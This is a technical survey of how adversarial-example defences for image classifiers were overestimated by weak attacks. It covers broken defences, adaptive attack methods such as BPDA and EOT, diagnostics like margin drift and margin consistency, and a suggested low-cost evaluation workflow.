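Networks that suffer catastrophic overfitting learn during training to defeat a weak attack. Other defences contain a component that makes an attack fail, sometimes without their developers noticing. An attack designed to bypass that component can push accuracy 50 percentage points or more below the published figure.

Most of the early cases come from three studies. Uesato and colleagues (2018) retested five defences, four of which they suspected of merely hiding mistakes from the original attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defences that claimed, without mathematical proof, to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the network. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial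 Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) tested thirteen newer defences.

| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy claimed | Accuracy found | Retested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 75% | about 10% | Uesato and colleagues |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
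| Error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10 | 57% | under 5% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| JPEG compression | ImageNet | 15% | 0% | Uesato and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 36% | about 1% | Uesato and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
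| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet | 75% | 0% | Uesato and colleagues |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 47% | 47% | Uesato and colleagues |

The perturbation budget is about 8/255 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, Uesato and colleagues use 2/255 and Athalye and colleagues use about 8/255. The "claimed" figures from Uesato and colleagues come from their own replications of the original evaluations.

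The three ImageNet defences scored between 15% and 75% under the first attack and about 1% or less under the second, so their ranking under the first attack was no guide to their accuracy under the second. The first figures in the two PixelDefend rows differ by 29 points because they come from different evaluations. The second figures are nearly the same, although the two groups used different attacks.

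### Why the first attacks failed

The simplest mistake was to attack only part of the defence. The guided denoiser is a neural network that cleans an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Its developers tested it with a transfer attack, in which they made images that fooled the classifier alone and then fed them to the combined system. But the denoiser is differentiable, so PGD can attack both parts as a single network. When Uesato and colleagues did this, accuracy fell from 75% to zero.

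Other defences contain a step with no useful gradient. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers. Suppose a step rounds each value to the nearest multiple of 4. A value of 9 becomes 8, and a tiny change makes no difference, so the gradient is zero. But 5 becomes 4 and 13 becomes 12, so over that longer distance the average slope is 1. SPSA, the gradient-free attack that Uesato and colleagues used on JPEG compression and PixelDefend, makes comparisons like this for all pixel values at once. It draws a random vector $v$ of +1s and −1s, measures the loss $f$ a distance $\delta$ away in both directions, and averages this estimate of the gradient over many draws:

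$$\frac{f(x+\delta v)-f(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\,v$$

Athalye and colleagues developed backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the image through the real defence but uses a smooth substitute for the troublesome step when calculating the gradient. If the step barely changes the image, the substitute can be the identity function, whose slope is 1 everywhere. Thermometer encoding needs a different substitute because it turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones and four zeros, and the row changes only when the value crosses a threshold. Using a smooth ramp in place of these jumps in the gradient calculation lowered accuracy from 80% to 30%.

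The k-winners-take-all defence was designed to destroy the gradient by introducing discontinuities inside the network. Each layer keeps its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defence by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. That is two million gradient evaluations per image, compared with 20 for a single run of 20-step PGD.

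Randomness causes a different problem, because the gradient changes every time the attack computes it. One defence resizes each image by a random amount and pads it with a border of random width. Its developers attacked 21 fixed patterns of resizing and padding at once, which produced changes that worked on those patterns but not on new ones. The standard remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), draws new patterns $t$ at every step and follows the average gradient:

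$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right]$$

The developers had dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally "impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried one out and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted a success only if the network misclassified the image all ten times.

Saturated losses are harder to spot in a paper because the fault can be in the code. The error-correcting defence combines many networks that each answer a yes-or-no question. Its code squeezed their outputs into the range from 0 to 1, took a logarithm, applied a softmax and, for the cross-entropy loss, took another logarithm. Rounding errors made the gradient unreliable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary operations and used a margin loss, which reduced accuracy to less than 20%. They then ran a separate search for each of the nine wrong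 classes, with five restarts, and counted a success at any step, which reduced accuracy to below 5%.

Rescaling the scores doesn't always fix a saturated loss. Another of the thirteen defences typically gave one class a score near 0 and the others scores near −200. Dividing the scores by a constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. When Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for an adversarial example in each class separately, using the distances the defence uses to pick a class, accuracy fell below 0.5%.

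Very long computations can also make the gradient useless. PixelDefend adjusts an image many times so that it looks more like the training images. An attack that computes the gradient must work back through every adjustment, as if each were another layer of the network, and the gradient shrinks towards zero on the way. SPSA does not need this gradient, and BPDA treats the adjustments as the identity function when computing it. BPDA was less effective against Defense-GAN, which applies a similar idea to MNIST. It succeeded on 45% of images, the only partial success among the seven defences that Athalye and colleagues broke.

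### Defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still broke all thirteen defences they examined, without needing new techniques. Developers had often made the mistake of reusing an adaptive attack from an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own.

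One of the thirteen is a detector that adds random noise to an image and rejects the image if the class scores change unusually. Its developers combined PGD with EOT to account for the randomness and still claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. Their attack was easy to detect because the objective PGD maximised makes the network extremely confident in the wrong class, and the detector also picks up unusual confidence.

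Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for changes that gave the image the same scores as an ordinary picture of another class. The changed images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of them, or 10% in a version with more kinds of noise. Adding EOT, which had not been useful with the wrong objective, cut detection to zero.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. This conflicts directly with the approach of AutoAttack, which runs the same four attacks on every network.

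### A defence built to pass AutoAttack

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) describe a network on which AutoAttack fails badly. They put a small denoising front end before a classifier and trained only the front end, for at most one pass through the training data, with a learning rate of around one millionth. The front end is fully differentiable, has no random parts and barely changes the image, so nothing in its design suggests gradient masking.

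They also built ensembles that pick one of three models at random for each prediction. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Without an attack, all four versions score 91% or 92%.

| Network | PGD | Square Attack | BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0% | 1% | not run |
| One model with front end | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random choice of three | 2% | 76% | not run |
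| Random choice of three, with front ends | 89% | 74% | 3% |

AutoAttack would expose either trick alone. The front end defeats PGD but not Square Attack. The random choice of model defeats Square Attack but not PGD. Square Attack probably fails because switching models also changes the score, which obscures the effect of the attack's own changes to the image. Together, the two tricks defeat both attacks. BPDA, which skips the front end when computing the gradient, easily breaks the combination.

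The most extreme result comes from models whose classifiers were also adversarially trained. The table shows random ensembles of these models, all attacked at 8/255. The stronger attack computes perturbations on the classifier without the front end, then applies them to the full ensemble.

| Budget in adversarial training | AutoAttack | Transfer attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 90.8% ± 2.5 | 18.2% ± 3.6 |
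| 4/255 | 89.0% ± 2.8 | 35.6% ± 4.3 |
| 8/255 | 80.2% ± 3.5 | 45.2% ± 4.4 |

The three ensembles' order under AutoAttack is the reverse of their order under the transfer attack. The first two are too close under AutoAttack to separate, but the third is clearly the worst there and the best under the transfer attack. Without adversarial training, the best ensemble with front ends scored about 74% under AutoAttack and 5% under BPDA.

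RobustBench would reject these ensembles because they are random, but developers also run AutoAttack on their own random defences. When they do, the software prints a warning, which Boytsov and colleagues call easy to miss, and recommends a version with EOT that omits Square Attack. Boytsov and colleagues added Square Attack back in, and the ensembles still appeared robust. Randomness alone does not explain this, because AutoAttack gave plausible results (29% to 47%) on random ensembles of three adversarially trained models with different architectures and no front ends.

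### Ensemble everything everywhere

"Ensemble everything everywhere" was proposed as a genuine defence, unlike the network Boytsov and colleagues built to show a weakness in the test. The defence makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them with an operation called CrossMax. For each class, CrossMax subtracts the highest scores and then uses the third-highest of what remains, so no single layer can decide the result.

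Besides its accuracy, the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defence seemed promising because an attack that pushed a blank image towards "cat" produced cat-like features, which earlier researchers had seen in networks that really were robust. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its developers' code and strengthened the attack one step at a time.

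| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the largest single drop in accuracy, 21 points, came when Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average while searching for adversarial perturbations. They then tested the perturbations on the real defence, with CrossMax in place, so the drop shows that CrossMax had been masking the gradient. These figures come from only 100 test images, but the sampling error of about 6 points near 11% accuracy is small compared with the 51-point fall. Zhang and colleagues could not test the larger models for which the developers had reported higher accuracies, because those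 models were not released.

The first version of this re-evaluation was wrong. It ran several attacks in sequence and measured each change from the previous attack's output instead of the original image, so the total change could far exceed the budget. This made the attack look too strong, although implementation bugs usually make attacks too weak. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's developers, found the bug. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original defence. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) list unverified implementations among the main reasons why robustness tests are unreliable.

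### A 2026 defence without adversarial training

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a network that never trained on attacked images. Its units behave like coupled oscillators that start in random states, and it first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another. The highest AutoAttack figure they list from RobustBench is 75.28%, though that network has no random parts.

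They ran more checks than many developers do:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 86.81% |
| AutoAttack, random version with EOT | 76.63% |
| PGD with EOT, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD with EOT, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| Transfer from a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

In the last row, a transfer attack from a ResNet-50 fooled the network on 16% of the images, while AutoAttack, with full access to the network, fooled it on only 10%. Transfer attacks usually work poorly between networks this different, since a ResNet-50 has no oscillators. Athalye and colleagues treat a transfer attack outperforming a full-access attack as a symptom of masked gradients. Habibi and colleagues report a headline accuracy of 76.63%, although their own results already put the network's worst-case accuracy at 70.59% or below. They acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower accuracy further.

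They take Square Attack's weak result as evidence against gradient masking. This is poor evidence for a random network, because Square Attack also left the plain random ensemble of Boytsov and colleagues with 76% accuracy, while PGD reduced the same ensemble to 2%.

None of the paper's five kinds of test is an attack designed for the oscillators, and the random version of AutoAttack includes no targeted attacks. A next step that needs little compute would be to transfer adversarial perturbations from a copy of the same network with fixed starting states, since transfer works best between similar networks. This would also help explain why accuracy under AutoAttack falls from 76.63% to 0.03% when each oscillator has four dimensions instead of two. The two-dimensional version may really be more robust, or the attack may miss adversarial examples that exist for it.

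### How common such collapses are

These cases show that large collapses happen and what causes them, but they are a poor guide to how often. Uesato and colleagues mostly chose defences they expected to break. Tramèr and colleagues reported every defence they had selected, whatever the outcome, but they chose one example of each idea rather than a typical sample. Failed attacks are also less likely to be published. Carlini and colleagues' 2019 statement that most proposed defences are quickly shown to be incorrect was an expert judgement rather than a count.

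The study by Athalye and colleagues comes closest to measuring how common these failures are, because it covers every eligible defence at one 2018 conference. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Even if those nine were a random sample of all defences, the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 94%. In the 2020 AutoAttack survey, 13 of 49 networks without random parts lost more than 10 percentage points of robust accuracy. The two shares differ partly because the survey included many more adversarially trained networks, and the only two defences from the 2018 conference that survived were both forms of adversarial training.

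### Why adversarial training is different

Attacks on plain adversarial training have mostly lowered its measured accuracy by only a few points. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce accuracy below the 47% that Mądry and colleagues had claimed, and the AutoAttack survey later measured 44.04% on the network Mądry and colleagues had published. Uesato and colleagues tried SPSA on a similar network in case the network's gradients were misleading. Accuracy under SPSA alone was 51%, and only 0.2% of the images withstood PGD but not SPSA. Zhang and colleagues write that every other kind of empirical defence has eventually been broken. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) likewise describes adversarial training as still robust in practice, although it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on unaltered images and doesn't protect against other kinds of change.

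But adversarial training is much less reassuring when combined with a component that masks gradients. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone, and k-winners-take-all kept almost none. The attack used in training also fails on these components, so the network isn't trained on the changes that would fool it. In the front-end experiments, AutoAttack left 70% accuracy on the ResNet-18 ensemble with ordinary classifiers and 80% to 91% on the ensembles with adversarially trained classifiers.

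## Predicting the drop from the weak attack's own record

A weak attack computes the class scores on the original image, the gradient there, and the scores after every step, but most evaluations keep only the final accuracy. If the discarded values predict which models will lose the most accuracy under a stronger attack, evaluators can run the stronger attack, which takes more compute, on only those models.

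### Four measurements on each image

*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (September 2026) tests this idea on 42 image encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of features. The researchers trained only a linear layer that turns those features into class scores.

For each image that the network classifies correctly, they find the wrong class with the highest score and measure the logit margin against it. They use the same wrong class throughout, even if another one overtakes it during the attack. The record for an image contains four numbers:

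- The clean margin, $M$, is the margin on the original image.
- The predicted drop, $L$, is the largest fall in the margin that the gradient at the original image predicts within the budget.
- The one-step drop, $D_1$, is how far the margin really falls after the step that should produce $L$.
- The iterative drop, $D_k$, is the largest fall at the end of any run of $k$-step PGD. The one-step result also counts as a candidate, so $D_k$ is never smaller than $D_1$.

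Dividing by $L$ gives three coordinates, which stay the same if all the class scores are multiplied by a positive constant:

$$\lambda = \frac{M}{L}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{L - D_1}{L}, \qquad \rho_k = \frac{D_k - D_1}{L}$$

The paper calls $\lambda$ the margin slack, $\kappa$ the one-step shortfall and $\rho$ the drift. The margin left after the attack is $M - D_k$. Since $M = \lambda L$ and $D_k = (1 - \kappa + \rho_k)L$, dividing what is left by $L$ gives

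$$m_k = \lambda + \kappa - 1 - \rho_k$$

The network still classifies the image correctly if $m_k$ is positive. Suppose the clean margin is 3.2 and the gradient predicts a drop of 2, so $\lambda = 1.6$. One step lowers the margin by only 1.4, so $\kappa = 0.3$. Ten steps lower it by 2.4, so $\rho = 0.5$. Then $m = 1.6 + 0.3 - 1 - 0.5 = 0.4$, and the classification is still correct. If 200 steps raise $\rho$ to 1.0, $m$ falls to −0.1 and the network misclassifies the image.

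Only $\rho$ depends on the number of steps. It measures how much the search gains by going beyond the first gradient step, and it can't exceed $2\gamma/L$, where $\gamma$ is the local linearity measure for this margin. A large $\rho$ therefore means the margin is far from linear within the budget.

### What ten steps show about 200

The study used 994 images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Attacks could change each image by a straight-line distance of at most 0.25, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The weak attack took 10 steps and the strong one took 200, and each ran five times at each of two step sizes. Survival is the share of initially correct images that stay correct against the chosen wrong class.

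ViT-B/16's survival fell from 60.1% to 8.4%, while DINO ViT-S/16's fell by only 2.0 points. The table shows how well several statistics from the 10-step attack rank the 42 encoders by the size of this drop.

| Statistic from the 10-step attack | Rank correlation with the fall |
|---|---|
| Survival | −0.006 |
| Median slack, $\lambda$ | −0.020 |
| Median of $\rho - \kappa$ | −0.013 |
| Median of $D_{10} - D_1$, not divided by $L$ | +0.580 |
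| Median drift, $\rho$ | +0.811 |

To allow for similarities between related encoders, the researchers resampled whole families as well as the encoders within them. The resulting 95% interval for the drift correlation was wide, from 0.423 to 0.945, but clearly above zero. The correlation was 0.882 on 11 encoders held out from the main analysis, 0.819 under the maximum norm, and 0.717 when the weak attack had one restart instead of five.

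The third row of the table shows why the paper keeps $\kappa$ and $\rho$ separate. For example, two images with $\lambda = 1.4$ can both survive with $m = 0.4$. On the first, $\kappa$ and $\rho$ are both 0, so the margin falls exactly as predicted and the search finds nothing more. On the second, both are 0.8, so one step achieves a fifth of the predicted drop and the search makes up the rest by changing direction. The second image is more likely to fail under a longer attack. On five encoders, the researchers took images that had survived a 200-step attack and ran a 500-step attack on them. The longer attack broke none of the 478 images with low $\kappa$ and low $\rho$, but 79 of the 283 with high values of both.

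### Choosing which models to test further

Seventeen of the 42 encoders lost at least 20 points between 10 and 200 steps. Suppose an evaluator can run the 200-step attack on only 11 encoders. Choosing the 11 with the highest drift would catch 11 of those 17, while choosing the 11 with the highest survival would catch five, about as many as a random choice would (4.5 on average).

According to the paper's introduction, the weak attack took 2.15 GPU-hours for all 42 encoders and the strong one took 41.03. If each encoder takes about the same time to attack, running the weak attack on all 42 and the strong one on 11 would take about 13 GPU-hours.

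Running the strong attack on only the 21 encoders with the highest drift still misses two of the 17 fragile ones, which have below-average drift ranks. An evaluator who needs to be sure about a particular model therefore has to run the strong attack on it, whatever its drift.

### The fall and the final accuracy are different targets

The correlation of −0.006 shows that the accuracy an encoder retains after 10 attack steps doesn't predict how much further it falls by 100 steps. It can still predict the encoder's accuracy at 100 steps, so the 10-step attack may still be useful for ranking encoders. Both correlations can be calculated because the paper lists accuracy for 11 encoders under 10 and 100 steps of untargeted Auto-PGD.

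| Statistic at 10 steps | Correlation with the fall | Correlation with accuracy at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.24 | +0.85 |
| Median drift | +0.90 | −0.80 |

On these encoders, accuracy at 10 steps predicts the ranking at 100 steps well but predicts the size of the drop poorly. Accuracies at 10 steps range from 21% to 82%, so much of the order survives even when the drops differ in size. Some of the predicted rankings are still seriously wrong. For example, ConvNeXt-Small is more accurate than ResNet-18 at 10 steps (55.5% against 39.8%) but less accurate at 100 (28.0% against 38.1%).

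An evaluator who checked drift would have had reason to doubt that lead, since drift is 0.497 for ConvNeXt-Small and 0.288 for ResNet-18. Evaluators should therefore use accuracy to find promising models and drift to decide which of those need a stronger attack. With only 11 encoders, the difference between 0.85 and 0.80 is too small to show which statistic ranks final accuracy better.

### How far the drift result reaches

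The 42 encoders had no defence against adversarial attacks, and the attack budgets were small. Under the maximum norm, the study used a budget of 0.375/255, less than a tenth of the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. At 1/255, the correlation between drift and the fall in accuracy dropped to 0.388, because the typical encoder still classified only 6% of its images correctly after 10 steps, so its accuracy could not fall much further.

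The researchers also tested four robust encoders, and none lost an image between 10 and 200 steps. Their slack was typically 4 to 39 higher than that of undefended encoders with the same architecture. At least one had about the same drift as its undefended counterpart and still lost nothing, so anyone comparing robust with undefended encoders has to judge drift against slack. The test provides little evidence about adversarially trained networks at standard budgets, where accuracy does fall, because a predictor can't be checked on models that lose nothing.

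Low drift also doesn't make a model robust. The researchers retrained parts of two encoders, once with local linearity regularisation and once with an objective that lowers drift while preserving slack. On Swin-B, linearity regularisation cut drift by 1.015 and raised 50-step survival by 7.5 points. The slack-preserving objective cut drift by 0.541 but raised survival by 25.7 points, because it left slack unchanged while linearity regularisation reduced it.

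A more basic limit is that both attacks target the same single wrong class, and the strong attack differs only in taking more steps. Drift can therefore indicate that an attack would gain from more steps, but the study doesn't show that it can identify an attack aimed at a poor target class. When the researchers recalculated the margins against whichever wrong class scored highest, the correlation was still 0.797. But they didn't test whether drift predicts the drop in accuracy under an attack that targets each wrong class separately. Attacks of that kind caused most of the largest drops among Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks.

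Masked gradients could also make drift misleadingly low. If neither one step nor ten lowers the margin, $\rho$ is zero, as it would be on a perfectly linear network. $\kappa$ should distinguish the two cases, since under masking it is close to 1 because the predicted drop never happened. Where the gradient is exactly zero, $L$ is also zero and the coordinates are undefined. The study excludes such images, but an evaluator testing a new defence should count them.

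### Loss curves and failure times

An August 2026 study, *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of a 20-step PGD attack on three small networks for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. One network had ordinary training, and the other two had adversarial training with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The two adversarially trained networks had similar average final losses, 0.388 and 0.440, but their accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. The paper concludes that loss curves don't reliably separate robust models from weak ones.

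This comparison is not a fair test of the loss curves, because the paper plots them at a budget of 0.1. At that budget the two networks have accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, so their losses should be similar.

The paper's result on gradient directions is more convincing. The average cosine similarity between successive gradients at the start of the attack was 0.758 on one robust network and 0.198 on the other, although their accuracies at that budget differ by only 2.3 points. A steady gradient direction therefore does not measure robustness.

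The paper's preferred measure is the number of steps before the first mistake. This includes the share of images that never fail, which is robust accuracy under the same attack. The study ran no stronger attack either, so it can't show whether failure times predict a drop. Failure times are still worth saving, because an attack that is still breaking images in its last few steps has probably stopped too early. If the failures stop well before the end, the attack may have converged or become stuck.

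### Margin consistency

The class scores on unaltered images can also help predict the drop. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) compare two quantities for each image. The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the image that alters the prediction, and estimating it takes a lot of computation. The logit margin here is the gap between the two highest class scores, which takes one forward pass to compute. They call a model margin-consistent if both quantities rank all images in the same order.

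They prove that this property is necessary and sufficient for a logit-margin threshold to separate robust from vulnerable images at every budget. If the orders agree, the logit margin of the most robust vulnerable image is a threshold that separates the two groups perfectly. If the orders disagree on two images, some budget makes only one of them vulnerable, and no logit-margin threshold can flag that image without also flagging the other.

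Real models are only partly consistent. Ngnawé and colleagues use Kendall's coefficient to measure how well the two orders agree across all pairs of images. A value of 0.74 means they agree on 87% of pairs. The coefficient ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 on 17 of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks, from 0.74 to 0.85 on 13 CIFAR-100 networks, and from 0.63 to 0.78 on five ImageNet networks.

On networks like these, an evaluator can estimate robust accuracy for a whole test set by attacking a small part of it:

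1. Attack 500 random images and estimate the input margin of each.
2. Find the logit-margin threshold that best reproduces the robust accuracy on those 500.
3. Across the whole test set, count the correctly classified images with a logit margin above the threshold.

Ngnawé and colleagues report that this estimate closely matches RobustBench's accuracy for the consistent networks. Robust accuracy measured on 500 images alone has a sampling error of about ±4.4 points when it is near 50%. The scores for the other 9,500 images help correct for an unusually easy or hard sample.

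If the attack misses mistakes among the 500 images, though, the threshold will be too low and the estimate for the whole test set will be too high. Each network also needs its own threshold. The threshold that catches 95% of vulnerable images ranged from 1.20 on one CIFAR-10 network to 11.04 on another.

The two exceptions on CIFAR-10 had coefficients of 0.28 and 0.43. A threshold that caught 95% of their vulnerable images would also flag 83% of the robust ones. Both networks came from training methods meant to enlarge the input margin. In the 2020 AutoAttack survey, untargeted attacks overstated the accuracy of the less consistent one, the max-margin network, by 8 to 9 points. Low consistency might therefore signal a large drop, but one network can't establish this, and Ngnawé and colleagues didn't test it.

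### Automatic signs of a failed attack

Pintor and colleagues built six automatic tests for common faults. They run the first, second and last on ten images, and the other three on every image in the evaluation.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the original image | It is zero or can't be computed | Use a smooth substitute for the faulty step (BPDA) |
| Loss at 100 random points within a distance of 0.001 | It differs from the original by 10% or more on average | Average the gradient over many points (EOT) |
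| Predictions along the search path | The attack passed a misclassified image but returned a correct one | Return the best image found |
| Best loss in the last ten steps | It improved by at least 1% of its total range | Use more or larger steps |
| Prediction of the real model | The altered image fools only the substitute used in the attack | Attack the complete defence |
| Attack without a budget | It still fails | Change the loss |

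One defence, which combined several networks, kept 48% accuracy under the original 10-step attack, but the loss was still improving on every image when the attack stopped. Increasing the attack to 100 steps reduced accuracy to zero. Another defence had saturated scores that made the gradient vanish, and its accuracy fell from 95% to 1% when the attack used the scores directly.

The third test detects an error in the attack software. Pintor and colleagues found that PGD in four popular attack libraries returned the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the network. On a defence that randomly transforms its input, this error hid successful attacks on 33% of the images.

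The last test can give many warnings on a network whose accuracy barely falls under stronger attacks. It flagged three or four of ten images for the 28-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with unlabelled images, and two of ten for the max-margin network. In the AutoAttack survey, untargeted cross-entropy overstated accuracy by 1.9 points for the 28-layer network and 7.9 points for the max-margin network, so the network with the smaller drop produced more warnings. Pintor and colleagues call both evaluations unreliable. The test may be detecting a real fault in the search, but it doesn't show how much that fault affects measured accuracy within the normal budget.

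### Checks that need another attack

Many evaluators still rely on the 2019 checklist of Carlini and colleagues, whose tests compare the results of different attacks. The first four tests below check the attack's search, and the last two check for masked gradients.

| Comparison | Result that should cause concern | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many steps | Accuracy falls again | A search that converged on the wrong class |
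| One step against many | One step breaks more images | Any fault that affects both |
| Random noise against gradients | Noise breaks images that PGD doesn't | Most faults, because noise is so weak |
| A much larger budget | Accuracy stays above guessing | Mistakes missed only at the normal budget |
| Gradient-free attack | It breaks images that PGD doesn't | Randomness or other features that defeat both |
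| Transfer from another model | It breaks images that PGD doesn't | Mistakes the two models don't share |

These comparisons can expose errors that should have been obvious. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) describes an evaluation of the Sabre defence in which accuracy was higher after 100 steps of PGD than after one. A working iterative attack should reduce accuracy more than a single step does. The evaluation included no gradient-free or adaptive attack, which might have exposed the problem.

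Adding steps is the easiest check to misread, as the SSAT network in the training experiments showed. RobustBench uses a gradient-free check, flagging an entry when Square Attack gives a lower accuracy than the gradient-based attacks, but Pintor and colleagues warn that this won't catch every faulty evaluation. That may be why some large corrections on the leaderboard have no flag.

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) propose another test for masked gradients in *Guidance Through Surrogate*. Their attack uses the gradients of a second model to steer its search away from local optima. They identify label smoothing, which trains a network to give less certain answers, as one possible cause of masking in adversarially trained models.

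### An order of work for a small budget

The cheapest tests should come first, because a broken gradient makes the later results meaningless. For a CIFAR-10 network, the following order keeps most of the work close to the cost of FGSM-20:

1. **Test ten images.** Check for zero gradients and unstable losses, and run an attack without a budget. If the gradients are zero or the loss is unstable, repair the attack before running it on more images. If the unlimited attack fails, try another loss.
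2. **Run 20-step PGD on the whole test set and save the scores.** Use an implementation that ranks well in AttackBench, which Cinà and colleagues offer as a way to choose an attack. Move on to a longer attack if the loss is still improving or if drift is high compared with slack. If $\kappa$ is near 1 and $\rho$ near 0 on many images, look for masked gradients instead.
3. **Attack 200 of the surviving images one wrong class at a time.** Use 100 steps per class. If the estimated drop is large enough to change a comparison between models, run the targeted attack on the whole test set.
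4. **Attack 100 survivors with Square Attack, and try a transfer from a similar network.** If either one breaks images that the targeted attack couldn't, treat the gradients as unreliable and design an adaptive attack.
5. **Attack any unusual component directly.** If the defence adds randomness, a detector or a step that changes the image, it needs an adaptive attack even when every earlier test looks normal.

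Step 3 measures the drop instead of predicting it. It needs at most 180,000 gradient evaluations, compared with 200,000 for FGSM-20 on all 10,000 images. If the targeted search breaks a share $s$ of the sampled survivors, the expected drop is $s$ times the accuracy under the weak attack.

Two of Qin and colleagues' 40-layer softplus networks show how this could work. The adversarially trained network had 57.94% accuracy under FGSM-20, and their multi-targeted attack broke 14% of the survivors. If the shorter search broke the same share, it would break about 28 of 200, giving an estimated drop of 8.1 ± 2.8 points. The TRADES network had 53.03% accuracy under FGSM-20, and the search would break about 9 of 200 survivors, giving an estimated drop of 2.4 ± 1.5 points. The evaluator would learn that the first network's lead of 4.9 points is mostly or entirely due to the weak attack. Determining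 which network is better would take the full test set, because they are only 0.74 points apart under the multi-targeted attack.

On ImageNet, the same search can target the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. Evaluators who need a result for every image can use one of the faster substitutes for AutoAttack, provided steps 1 and 4 have shown no sign of masked gradients.

A larger standard attack can't replace step 5. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* describes AutoAttack as a response to the 2019 checklist, which calls for diverse attacks, proof of convergence and adaptive attacks. But AutoAttack is a fixed ensemble, so it can't supply the adaptive attacks. Carlini and colleagues argue that developers should work out which attack could defeat their particular defence and then try it, because existing attacks have only been tuned on existing defences.
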